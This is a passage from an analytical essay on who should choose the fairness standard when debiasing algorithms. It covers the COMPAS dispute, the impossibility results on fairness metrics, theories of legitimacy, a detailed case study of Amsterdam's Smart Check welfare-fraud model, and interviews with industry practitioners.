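# Who sets the corrective standard when debiasing AI systems

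## Why debiasing needs a standard and what would make one legitimate

Algorithmic bias usually means that a computer system treats some people or groups worse than it should. These systems estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, rank job applicants, price loans, recognise faces and produce text and images. Debiasing is the attempt to correct this by changing a system's data, training, outputs or use so that it comes closer to a chosen standard of unbiased behaviour.

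In 2016, reporters at ProPublica, an American news organisation, analysed COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to score the risk of reoffending, and concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) credits that report and a few other prominent cases with setting off the wave of research on fairness in machine learning. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the charge. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used the same court records and found that both sides' numbers held up. ProPublica had measured how often the tool wrongly flagged people who did not go on to reoffend, while Northpointe had measured how often a high-risk flag turned out to be right. More data would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what an unbiased tool would look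 like.

### Bias as departure from a norm

Part of the trouble is that people use "bias" sometimes as a plain description and sometimes as an accusation, as Danks and London (2017) complain in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*. They return to an older, more neutral sense, in which bias is deviation from a standard. An estimate is statistically biased if it deviates from the true population value, and a judgment is morally or legally biased if it deviates from a moral or legal norm.

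The same system can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers in the figures that Danks and London use. A model that reproduced that share exactly would have no statistical bias relative to the profession. Whether it had a moral bias would depend on why the share is so low and what it ought to be, neither of which can be determined from the model's accuracy. Conversely, developers of a model for allocating healthcare might deliberately train it on data that show the distribution they want instead of the existing one, making the model statistically biased so that it can be morally unbiased.

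Statistical standards sometimes conflict with legal or moral ones. A characteristic such as gender may help predict the outcome even though law or morality forbids its use. A developer who follows the norm then gets less accurate predictions. Danks and London doubt that "unbiased" means anything in such a case unless a norm is specified, and they regard an accusation of bias as uninformative until the accuser names the norm.

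Debiasing needs a standard even under a definition of bias that seems not to include one. A technical report from ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, defines bias as "systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". But every classifier treats people differently, since that is its purpose. Barr and colleagues, who adopt the definition, therefore have to separate the biases a system needs from the "unwanted" ones, and deciding which are unwanted requires a standard.

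### Mirroring the world or correcting it

Xiang (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, compares AI to a mirror of the society that produced its data. Some mirrors distort what they reflect. In 2012 a Boston app detected potholes through drivers' phones and undercounted them in poorer neighbourhoods, where fewer people had smartphones. Nearly everyone would call that a defect, and better data would fix it. The harder problem, she argues, is that even a perfect mirror would reflect society's injustices. Someone then has to decide whether the system should match the world as it is or as it should be.

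Historical records cannot settle which standard to use for debiasing. Matching the world as it is appeals because the data already exist, so anyone can check the match, and because it can look like a way to avoid choosing a standard.

Records show what happened under past practices, and whether those practices should continue is a separate question. Someone also has to choose which records to use. Danks and London give the example of a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh, which may be unbiased relative to Pittsburgh but badly biased relative to the United States. Records also depend on what the institution keeping them observes. Researchers studying risk scores want to know who reoffended, but the files contain only those whom the authorities caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures according to which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the authorities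 catch offenders from one group more often than from another, the records misstate the difference in reoffending between the groups. Finally, a system that allocates care or jail time changes the population it will later learn from, so a model that reproduces an unjust past helps produce data that seem to justify that past.

None of this shows that correction is always better. No dataset records the world as it should be, so somebody has to describe it. Xiang argues that once developers use synthetic training images instead of photographs of real people, they must specify every skin tone, body type and living room themselves, so the data is limited by what they can imagine.

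### The six parts of a corrective standard

"Less biased" is therefore an incomplete instruction. To act on it, someone has to make six choices, which together form a corrective standard:

1. The groups. Whose treatment gets compared with whose? National censuses divide people into ethnic groups in different ways and some countries refuse to collect data on race at all, so, as Xiang notes, no single scheme works everywhere.
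2. The outcome, or label. What does the system predict, and which record stands in for it? For COMPAS, recorded reoffending stands in for actual reoffending.
3. The fairness metric, a formula that compares how the system treats the groups. It might compare the shares flagged, the rates of error or the reliability of a flag.
4. The tolerated gap. Exact equality almost never occurs in real data, so the standard has to say how much inequality passes, as the four-fifths rule of American employment law does for selection rates.
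5. The acceptable cost, whether in accuracy, in money or in harm to somebody else. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag a future reoffender costs anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as flagging someone wrongly.
6. Whether to use the system at all, and for what. Xiang counts the moratoriums that some American jurisdictions placed on police use of facial recognition among the remedies for bias.

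A team that leaves part of the standard unspecified still sets that part by default. If it never discusses the tolerated gap, for example, it accepts whatever gap its product has. The parts also depend on one another. Some risk tools steer people towards support instead of punishment. A high score from these tools brings a benefit, so the metric should measure how often people are wrongly passed over rather than wrongly flagged.

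### What the mathematics rules out

Two results that grew out of the COMPAS dispute show why demanding every reasonable metric at once usually doesn't avoid the third choice.

The more general result concerns risk scores that express probabilities. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) define three fairness conditions. Calibration within groups means that in each group, about 30% of people with a score of 0.3, for example, have the predicted property. Balance for the positive class means that people who have the property receive the same average score in every group. Balance for the negative class requires the same for people who lack it.

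Each condition has a good argument for it. If scores are not calibrated, a judge has a reason to treat two defendants with the same score differently by race. Without balance for the negative class, people who will do nothing wrong get higher scores on average in one group than in the other, through no fault of their own.

The theorem is that a scoring method can meet all three conditions only if every case can be predicted perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members that have the property according to the labels. A companion theorem shows that a method that comes close to meeting all three conditions must be close to one of those two situations. Equal base rates are little help by themselves, because the scoring that Kleinberg and colleagues use to show that the conditions are then compatible gives everybody the same number, which is useless.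 The proof doesn't depend on a computer doing the scoring, so handing the decision back to human judges doesn't remove the conflict.

Chouldechova worked on the simpler case in which the system either flags a person or does not. For any one group, four quantities obey an identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the group's base rate. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share wrongly flagged among members who lack the property. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged members who really have it. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of members with the property whom the system flags. (She writes this last term as 1 − FNR, where FNR is the share that the system misses.)

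The identity follows from counting, as an example shows. In her data from Broward County, Florida, the base rate of reoffending was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants. Suppose a hypothetical tool catches 60% of future reoffenders in both groups, and 60% of its flags are right in both. Of 1,000 Black defendants, 510 reoffend and the tool flags 306 of them. Those 306 are 60% of all flags, so the tool also wrongly flags 204 of the 490 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 42%. The same steps for 1,000 white defendants give 156 wrong flags among 610 people, or 26%. Although the tool is equally reliable and equally sensitive for both groups, Black defendants who do not reoffend are much more likely to be flagged than white defendants who do not.

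The identity implies that when base rates differ between two groups, PPV, FPR and TPR cannot all be equal across them, except in the degenerate cases where flags are always right or never right. Any two of the three can still be equal. A developer can equalise both error rates and accept flags of unequal reliability, or keep the flags equally reliable and let one of the error rates differ.

These options affect people very differently. Chouldechova shows that if flagged defendants get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum, non-reoffenders in one group are punished more on average than those in the other, by an amount equal to the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. Closing the gap in false positive rates while keeping flags equally reliable for both groups would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who did reoffend.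 She thinks letting reliability differ may be better in at least some cases, and she finds that tolerating even a small difference in PPV allows a wide range of error rates. The fourth choice, how large a gap to tolerate, can therefore matter as much as the choice of metric.

The size of a disparity also depends on the denominator. The false positive share divides the number of people wrongly flagged in a group by the size of the whole group, including those who have the property. In the example above, the same 204 and 156 wrongly flagged people give shares of 20% and 16%, a much smaller difference than 42% and 26%.

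Both results take the labels as given. The 51% and 39% are rates of recorded reoffending, and a different label could move them closer together or further apart. The outcome someone picks in the second choice therefore affects how severe the conflict is in the third. The mathematics rules out impossible combinations but does not determine which of the remaining ones to choose. Kleinberg and colleagues say they are not recommending how to resolve the conflict, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

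### Legitimacy, correctness and acceptance

If several standards are mathematically possible, it matters who chooses among them. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, observes that an individual could once influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. Northpointe's chief executive could do so by telling the engineers to prefer one understanding of fairness to another. This is power over people who never dealt with the company, and it raises the question of legitimacy, which is what gives anyone the right to set a standard that others must live with.

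Being correct does not make a standard legitimate. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) give the example of someone who is much better with money than an impulsive friend. The friend would be richer if that person took over their finances, but the person still has no right to do so. Stone and Mittelstadt also cite apartheid South Africa, where it was right to enforce the law against murder even though the regime enforcing it was illegitimate.

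Lazar distinguishes between what power is for, how someone uses it, and who holds it, and he argues that good answers to the first two questions don't settle the third. He uses "legitimacy" for how someone uses power and "authority" for the right to hold it, whereas Stone and Mittelstadt call that right "legitimacy". The right to set a corrective standard involves both how power is used and who holds it, because someone with a valid mandate can exceed it.

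Some philosophers hold the opposite view, that the right to rule comes from ruling well. Whatever its merits for governments, this view is hard to apply to corrective standards. To give authority to whoever has the correct standard, people would first have to resolve their dispute over which standard is correct.

Public acceptance does not make a standard legitimate either. Social scientists often use "legitimacy" to mean that people believe an institution has the right to its power. Such beliefs can be wrong. Stone and Mittelstadt cite Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which were respected until their misconduct came out. They expect automated systems to mislead the public more than most institutions do, because people stop questioning what they use every day, computation seems objective, and firms keep the details secret. People whom institutions have long treated badly may also accept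 a system because they have learned to expect little.

The word "fairness" adds to the problem. Bygrave (2025), in *Fairness as crowd-pleaser*, argues that it is vague enough to hide political divisions, which is why so many causes adopt it. Wide support for fair AI is therefore weak evidence that people support any particular metric or gap. Acceptance still has practical value, because firms need it to keep operating and campaigners can threaten to withdraw it.

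Using a model requires a new mandate only when it creates a new relation of power, as when an outside vendor starts making what amount to policy decisions, or when automation changes what an existing authority can do. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that a lender with a lawful power to set loan terms keeps that power when it uses a model.

### Five tests

Consent, which is mostly how people hand over power in private life, rarely works for automated decisions. Many people do not know that a system is judging them, a defendant cannot take his case to a competitor, and the poor have the fewest alternatives. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best legitimate systems with low stakes. For systems with higher stakes, political theory suggests five tests: authorisation, public reasons, the influence of those affected, competence, and openness to challenge. A standard-setter can pass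 each test to a greater or lesser degree, and the tests become more demanding as the stakes rise.

Power is authorised when the people subject to it, or institutions that answer to them, have granted it. Lazar grounds the right to govern in democratic authorisation because one party's power over others is compatible with their equality if it depends on their say. This does not require a vote on every formula. Stone and Mittelstadt draw a comparison with insurance, where legislatures and regulators set the limits and insurers set premiums within them.

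A setter should also be able to give public reasons, meaning reasons that people can accept without sharing the setter's religion, philosophy or politics. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who applied it to the basics of a constitution, and others have since proposed it as a constraint on algorithmic decisions. It appeals because without it, one party's contested beliefs govern everyone else. Stone and Mittelstadt object that public reasons will often fail to settle a question, since reasonable people weigh wrongful detention against public safety differently and share no premise that fixes the right balance. That seems right, so the test can exclude bad justifications but can't choose among the acceptable ones. A setter who publishes no reasons still fails it.

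The case for influence starts from the same disagreement. If no argument will persuade everyone, the remaining way to treat people as equals is to give them a say in the outcome. Stone and Mittelstadt define equal influence as each individual having the same capacity to affect the decision as any other. No real democracy achieves this, and they judge a procedure's legitimacy by how far it falls short. Being heard is much weaker than having influence, since whoever sets the standard can listen to everyone without changing it.

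Unlike the other criteria, competence confers no right to decide, as the friend with the bad investments shows. It belongs on the list because an incompetent setter unknowingly hands the power to someone else. A legislature or a citizens' panel that demands equal PPV, equal FPR and equal TPR for groups with different base rates is asking for the impossible, and the engineers who build the system will then choose which demand to drop.

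Finally, a standard must be open to challenge, because whoever sets it can be wrong and circumstances change. Lazar requires that people harmed by a decision, or the public's representatives, be able to contest it and ultimately replace those in charge. This requires publicity, meaning that a reasonably competent citizen can find out whether those in power have a right to that power and use it properly. A firm that keeps its fairness metric and the gap it tolerates secret fails this requirement even if both are well chosen, because outsiders can't tell what to contest.

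## The decisions inside one corrective standard: Amsterdam's welfare model

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a machine-learning model meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Officials tested it for bias, corrected some of what they found, and let outsiders examine the code. Readers can therefore follow this corrective standard choice by choice and, for most choices, see who made them.

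Much of the evidence comes from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that asked the city for its code and documents in January 2023. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the newsroom's tests and returned the totals. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the results. With MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, the newsroom also interviewed the people involved for a story that the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Nobody outside the city can check the totals against the raw data, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The reporters saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers.

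### The purpose and the label

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and make unannounced home visits. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. The city's model, Smart Check, was supposed to take over the caseworker's first screening. The welfare department wanted it to perform better than the caseworkers, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and lead to fewer investigations, with a higher share ending in rejection. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection.

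Officials knew that a national algorithm for spotting fraud in childcare benefits had contributed to a scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over it in 2021. The department responded by setting out to build a better model, so the officials who wanted a model decided whether to use one at all before they chose any other part of the standard.

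The team of fraud investigators and data scientists then had to choose an outcome to predict. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and used "investigation-worthy" as the label. In effect, the city employees who had carried out those investigations made this second choice, because the model learned to repeat their verdicts. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, head of the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, whose group the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had more often been wrong about one ethnic group, the model could learn that this ethnic group commits more fraud.

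The label has another weakness, which the city's later bias tests could not detect because they all relied on the judgment of its own staff to decide whether a flag was correct. If staff were too suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, some flags counted as correct were mistakes, and the model was harsher on those applicants than the published figures show.

### The features and the groups

The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, including earlier benefits, the applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The team chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how much each feature adds to a score. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes, which can reveal a person's ethnic background.

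The model did not use nationality, but in the first tests it still wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, because the features it did use carried some of the same information. The city could discover this only because it kept data on nationality for testing.

The city also had to decide which groups to test. It checked characteristics such as age, gender, nationality and country of birth. It did not test parenthood, as a spokesperson confirmed after the story appeared, even though Amsterdam's previous scoring system had used it as a risk factor. So had a system in Rotterdam that Lighthouse Reports found to be biased against parents. The newsroom tested for parenthood and found a gap, described below.

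### Four metrics and two verdicts

Lighthouse Reports published four fairness metrics for the uncorrected model, comparing Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The table restates them per 1,000 applicants in each group, with the published percentages in brackets.

| Metric | What it compares | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flags as a share of the whole group | 346 of 1,000 (34.58%) | 530 of 1,000 (53.04%) | Non-Dutch |
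| False discovery rate | Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 137 of 346 (39.60%) | 177 of 530 (33.33%) | Dutch |
| False positive share | Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 137 of 1,000 (13.70%) | 177 of 1,000 (17.68%) | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags as a share of those not worth investigating | 137 of 530 (25.86%) | 177 of 403 (43.88%) | Non-Dutch |

The last row implies the base rates, which the newsroom did not print. If 137 wrong flags are 25.86% of the Dutch applicants who were not worth investigating, there were 137 / 0.2586, or about 530, such people in every 1,000 Dutch applicants. The other 470 were worth investigating, a base rate of 47%. The same calculation for non-Dutch applicants gives 403 who were not worth investigating and 597 who were, a base rate of about 60%.

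The model would seem biased against Dutch applicants if judged only by the false discovery rate, because a flag against one of them is more likely to be mistaken. By the other three metrics, it is biased against non-Dutch applicants. The size of the gap also depends on the denominator. Non-Dutch applicants fare about 30% worse by the false positive share and 70% worse by the false positive rate.

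These base rates can't describe Amsterdam's applicants in general. The training data came from people whom somebody had already chosen to investigate, so more than half of the cases carried the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7% of the people they screened. At much lower base rates, the choice of metric would matter less. If 3% of Dutch and 4% of non-Dutch applicants were really worth investigating, 970 and 960 of every 1,000 would not be, and dividing the wrong flags by those numbers or by 1,000 would give nearly the same comparison. The gap between 30% and 70% is large only because so many people in the sample carried the label.

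### Why the city chose the false positive share

The city decided to equalise the false positive share. People it investigates without cause can have their payments delayed and their private lives searched, and the city reasoned that if such mistakes are unavoidable, each group should bear an equal share of them. It rejected the false discovery rate because that metric focuses on how efficient the model's predictions are rather than on the model's overall effect on vulnerable groups.

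This is a public reason and a good argument against the false discovery rate, because flags that are equally reliable across groups can still lead investigators to many more innocent people in one group.

The argument about harm is a weaker reason to prefer the false positive share to the false positive rate, because the rate also counts people investigated without cause. Suppose a model meets the city's standard perfectly, wrongly flagging 150 of every 1,000 applicants in each group. With the base rates above, 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants and 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants are blameless, so a blameless applicant has a 28% chance of being flagged if Dutch and a 37% chance if not. The standard spreads the burden evenly across groups, but blameless people in the group with more labelled cases still face a higher risk. That may be acceptable, and the difference might be tiny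 among ordinary applicants. Choosing between the two measures is still a choice about who should bear a risk, and the argument about harm does not settle it.

Officials seem to have made this choice among themselves and their advisers. The city's guide, *The Fairness Handbook* (Muhammad, 2022), came with an introduction saying that assessing a model's fairness requires data scientists, domain experts and end users. The end users of a fraud model are the staff who work with it, not the applicants it scores.

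### Reweighting the training data

The analytics team ran the first model in May 2022 and found that it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. It was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants, as the table shows, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team knew the project would end if they could not fix this, and turned to a technique called reweighting.

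Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on past cases, and reweighting makes some of those cases count more than others. Among applicants whom staff had labelled as worth investigating, the team gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals. Among applicants without the label, it did the reverse.

In an invented example, 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants carry the label. Reweighting counts each labelled Western case and each unlabelled non-Western case 1.25 times, and each unlabelled Western case and each labelled non-Western case 0.83 times. Both groups then have a weighted base rate of 50%, so the model gains less from treating features common among non-Western applicants as signs of trouble.

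Reweighting undoes some of the damage if caseworkers had labelled non-Western applicants too harshly, but it teaches the model to overlook a real difference if the labels were right. The technique works the same way in both cases, so using it doesn't show which is true. The weights also don't take false positives into account, so the team had to retrain the model and then check whether the metric they cared about had improved.

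After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. "Because it was fair … we could continue the process," said Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot. "Fair" here meant that the team had nearly closed the gap on one metric between the groups it had targeted. The team did not try to correct the other gaps, and men remained more likely than women to face a wrongful investigation.

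Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than people without children before the correction, and the gap was wider afterwards. Lighthouse Reports thinks the correction for nationality probably caused this. That is plausible, because nationality was not an input to the model, so the new weights could affect it only through its 15 features, and parents may share some of those features with the groups that the team was correcting for. The city had not tested for parenthood, so it tolerated whatever gap the correction produced without weighing the interests of parents against those of migrants.

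Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, raised a related objection in a letter to officials. He wrote that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, and that even a model that treated migrant women fairly as a group might fail those in certain postal codes. Such biases would be hard to detect. Adding groups to the test indefinitely can't resolve his objection, because each subdivision leaves fewer people to compare, so someone has to decide which groups matter enough to protect.

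### How far the metrics really conflict

The correction improved the false positive figures, but the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports argues that when base rates differ, it is mathematically certain that reducing bias measured by the false positive rate will increase bias measured by the false discovery rate, statistical parity or both.

That goes beyond what the mathematics shows. Chouldechova's result shows only that flag reliability and both error rates cannot all be exactly equal across groups. Narrowing one gap does not always widen another, as the newsroom's own figures show.

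Suppose someone had cancelled a random quarter of the original model's flags against non-Dutch applicants. The share of non-Dutch applicants flagged would have fallen from 53% to 40%, and their false positive rate from 44% to 33%, both much closer to the Dutch figures. Their false positive share would have dropped to 13.3%, almost level with the Dutch 13.7%. Their false discovery rate would have stayed at 33%, because random cancellation removes correct and incorrect flags in the same proportion. None of the gaps in the table would have grown. This would still be a poor policy, because it treats people differently by nationality and misses another 88 cases worth investigating per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, but none of the four metrics would show those missed cases.

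Three of the four metrics can be equal across the two groups at once. If a model flagged 400 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, and 140 of those flags were wrong in each, the groups would match on statistical parity, false discovery rate and false positive share. But the false positive rate would be 26% for Dutch applicants and 35% for the others. Only testing would show whether anyone could build such a model from Amsterdam's data.

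Because a gain on one metric does not always have to cause a loss on another, officials can't excuse the wider gap in false discovery rates as an unavoidable result of their choice. The gap resulted from this correction applied to this model, and another correction might have done better. The newsroom also calls the loss to parents unavoidable, but no theorem shows that fairness between nationalities requires it.

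### The refusal and the decision to go on

The people whom Smart Check would score had some representation through the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who spoke for them. City employees first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021 and met with it twice more. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" recalled Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s.

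The Council got the city to use fewer variables than planned and to remove some that could introduce bias, including age. Benefit recipients and their advocates therefore helped decide which features the model could use, a say that most people scored by an algorithm never get.

The Council did not get its main demand, which was for the city to discontinue the experiment. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that the algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its objection did not depend on the exact percentage, although the city could have replied that 3% understated what there was to find, since the model looked for applications worth investigating for any reason, including honest mistakes. The Council was asking whether a small amount of fraud justified scoring everybody who applied, and the city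 could not answer that by choosing a fairness metric.

The Council also refused two months before the first bias tests, so a better result in those tests would not have resolved its objection. It disputed whether the city should have the model, while city staff were working out how the model could treat groups equally.

The city went ahead. De Koning doubted that the whole Council would ever have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system and its members feared another scandal. He may be right about their vote, but this is a weak reason for going ahead, since fear of investigators who can demand bank records is relevant evidence about the harm a wrong flag does. Consulting a group that officials expect to refuse gives it influence over the main question only if its refusal can change the plan.

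A better argument for overriding the Council is that its 15 members were advisers whom nobody had elected to decide the city's welfare policy, and that other residents also have an interest in how the city spends public money. Such a decision would normally belong to the elected city council. But officials had set March 2023 as the start of the pilot, and they informed the elected council only that month, years into the project. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved Smart Check by then, but none of them had a mandate from the voters.

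The city's audit office, in a report on Amsterdam's algorithms generally, urged the mayor and aldermen to make decisions about fairness themselves and to discuss with the elected council how certain the city should be that it had excluded bias. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter of October 2023, the mayor and aldermen accepted this and promised that high-risk algorithms would in future come to them for approval. The letter came after the pilot had run and does not name Smart Check, but it concerns the same gap in authorisation.

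Open Research Amsterdam, a platform that collects examples of citizen participation in the city's AI projects, later listed Smart Check among them and credited the Participation Council with "valuable input". Its summary omits that the Council had asked the city to stop. The Participation Council no longer exists. In December 2023 the executive proposed repealing the ordinance that had established it, and the elected council did so (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The timing does not prove that Smart Check was the reason. The rules for a later Advisory Council let the executive appoint members and exclude anyone whose membership of the Participation Council had ended under the old ordinance (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

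### The pilot

Sources give different dates for the pilot. Officials had planned to start it in March 2023. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public list of government algorithms called the Algorithm Register, gives April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The Lighthouse Reports dates are probably the most accurate, because the newsroom analysed results from the pilot, whereas the register entry describes the pilot as not yet complete. The simplest explanation is that the start was delayed.

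Accounts also differ on the design. In one, a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model. In the other, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no comparison. In both accounts, real applicants now faced consequences, although a flag led only to further checks by staff and a person made the final decision.

The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model. This led to more investigations instead of fewer, and they were hardly more likely than before to find a problem. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low. The model was trained on data in which more than half of the cases carried the label, so it greatly overestimated how common problems were in ordinary applications. Raising the threshold could have fixed that.

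The bias was harder to explain because it had changed direction. In the first tests, it had disadvantaged migrants and men. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had also been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, but no one has shown why a model corrected for the opposite bias would develop a similar pattern.

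Some of the gap may have been due to chance. If 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, the gap would be about 22%. A model that treated men and women identically would still produce a gap at least that large roughly 15% of the time by chance. The real counts may support a firmer conclusion. But a tolerated gap needs a sample size and a margin of error, or officials will not know whether a pilot has failed.

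### The end, and the process that came back

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the elected council that he had decided to stop the pilot. The overview page of Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to autumn 2024, but also places it nearly a year after the reporting began, which points to 2023. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

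De Koning and others wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing, but he said the city could not say definitely that the model was not discriminating. Groot Wassink, who had to defend the standard in public, later told the elected council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The prospect of criticism from the council, which had no vote on starting the pilot, helped end the pilot and the standard with it.

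The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still states that the model treats almost all groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do. The pilot supported neither claim, and the entry does not explain why the city gave the model up.

Caseworkers went back to screening applications. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objects that returning to them was also a decision, since the city's own analysis had found the caseworkers biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

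Their point is strong against anyone who thinks that stopping the model removed discrimination from Amsterdam's welfare system. It is a much weaker argument for Smart Check, because the pilot gave no good evidence that the model was fairer than the caseworkers or better at the job. It also does little to answer van der Vliet. Asked about bias in the existing process, she agreed that it was discriminatory and said that her group had always said so. She and other advocates had wanted the city to address the paperwork, officials' distrust of applicants, and benefits that lagged behind the cost of living. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

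## Standards chosen by developers

Amsterdam released enough code, documents and test results for outsiders to trace most of its choices. Companies rarely do this, so researchers have learned much of what they know about how commercial teams set standards by asking team members.

### Inside the product team

In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues made the first systematic study of the challenges commercial product teams face in building fairer systems. They interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 major companies and surveyed 267 practitioners. They recruited partly from teams whose products had drawn press coverage for bias, so the sample probably leans towards people who take the problem seriously.

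Even these teams often tested for whatever their members thought of. One interviewee described the process as everyone collecting "all the things that they can think of that could be offensive". This leaves gaps the team cannot see. Customers told the developers of one image-captioning system that it recognised celebrities from some countries but kept misidentifying major ones from others. Adding pictures was harder than it sounded because, as one developer who knew what Beyoncé looked like pointed out, nobody on the team would know what a missing Taiwanese star looked like.

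Only 23% of the roughly 70 respondents asked said it was very or extremely accurate that their team had a fairness metric. Some teams had searched the research literature, but it mostly dealt with systems that share out limited goods and offered little help with an image captioner that labelled female doctors as nurses. The captioner's team solved the problem by replacing both "doctor" and "nurse" with "healthcare professional". This made the captions less informative, a loss the team accepted on its users' behalf.

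Teams could decide just as informally when to stop adding data. A product manager, asked how a team knows how much new data will fix a gap, answered that it was "just hope and trial and error".

Teams also had to fit fairness work around other priorities. Only 21% of respondents said their team gave it a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said none at all. Most interviewees said their employers generally did not reward it. About half of the respondents strongly agreed that their teams often found serious problems only after release. One engineer said, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". Teams therefore add a group to their tests sooner if its members can draw attention online.

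Some practitioners doubted that they should be the ones to choose the standard. A technical director pointed out that machine learning relies on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. For someone who wants a different future, the director asked, "am I in the position to define the future for society or not?"

Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, found similar gaps in 26 interviews with practitioners from many countries. Ten described deriving fairness requirements from problems they noticed in the data, such as too few examples of some group. Only two described working them out with experts or other stakeholders. Practitioners often gave deadlines, unfinished features and the model's overall performance priority over fairness. One participant thought a Covid-19 model was fair if its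 accuracy exceeded 80%, although overall accuracy does not measure how well a model works for each group.

Ten of the 26 interviewees also said that their organisations kept no official record of fairness requirements, which makes the requirements hard for even a colleague to dispute. The people who interpreted the requirements were technical and domain experts, cross-functional teams and managers. The study has no category for the people the systems evaluate. Twenty-six interviews can't show how common any of this is, or whether practice has improved since the earlier study.

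### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Even a developer who makes a sensible choice and meets a respectable fairness metric can still treat one group much worse. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems buy software to find the patients who need the help most.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year. The study used records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients whose care a large academic hospital managed between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

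The manufacturer had chosen the patient's medical costs in the coming year as the outcome the tool would predict. The tool did not use race, and its scores were well calibrated for cost. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, for example, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Anyone who compared only costs would have found that a given score meant nearly the same thing for both groups.

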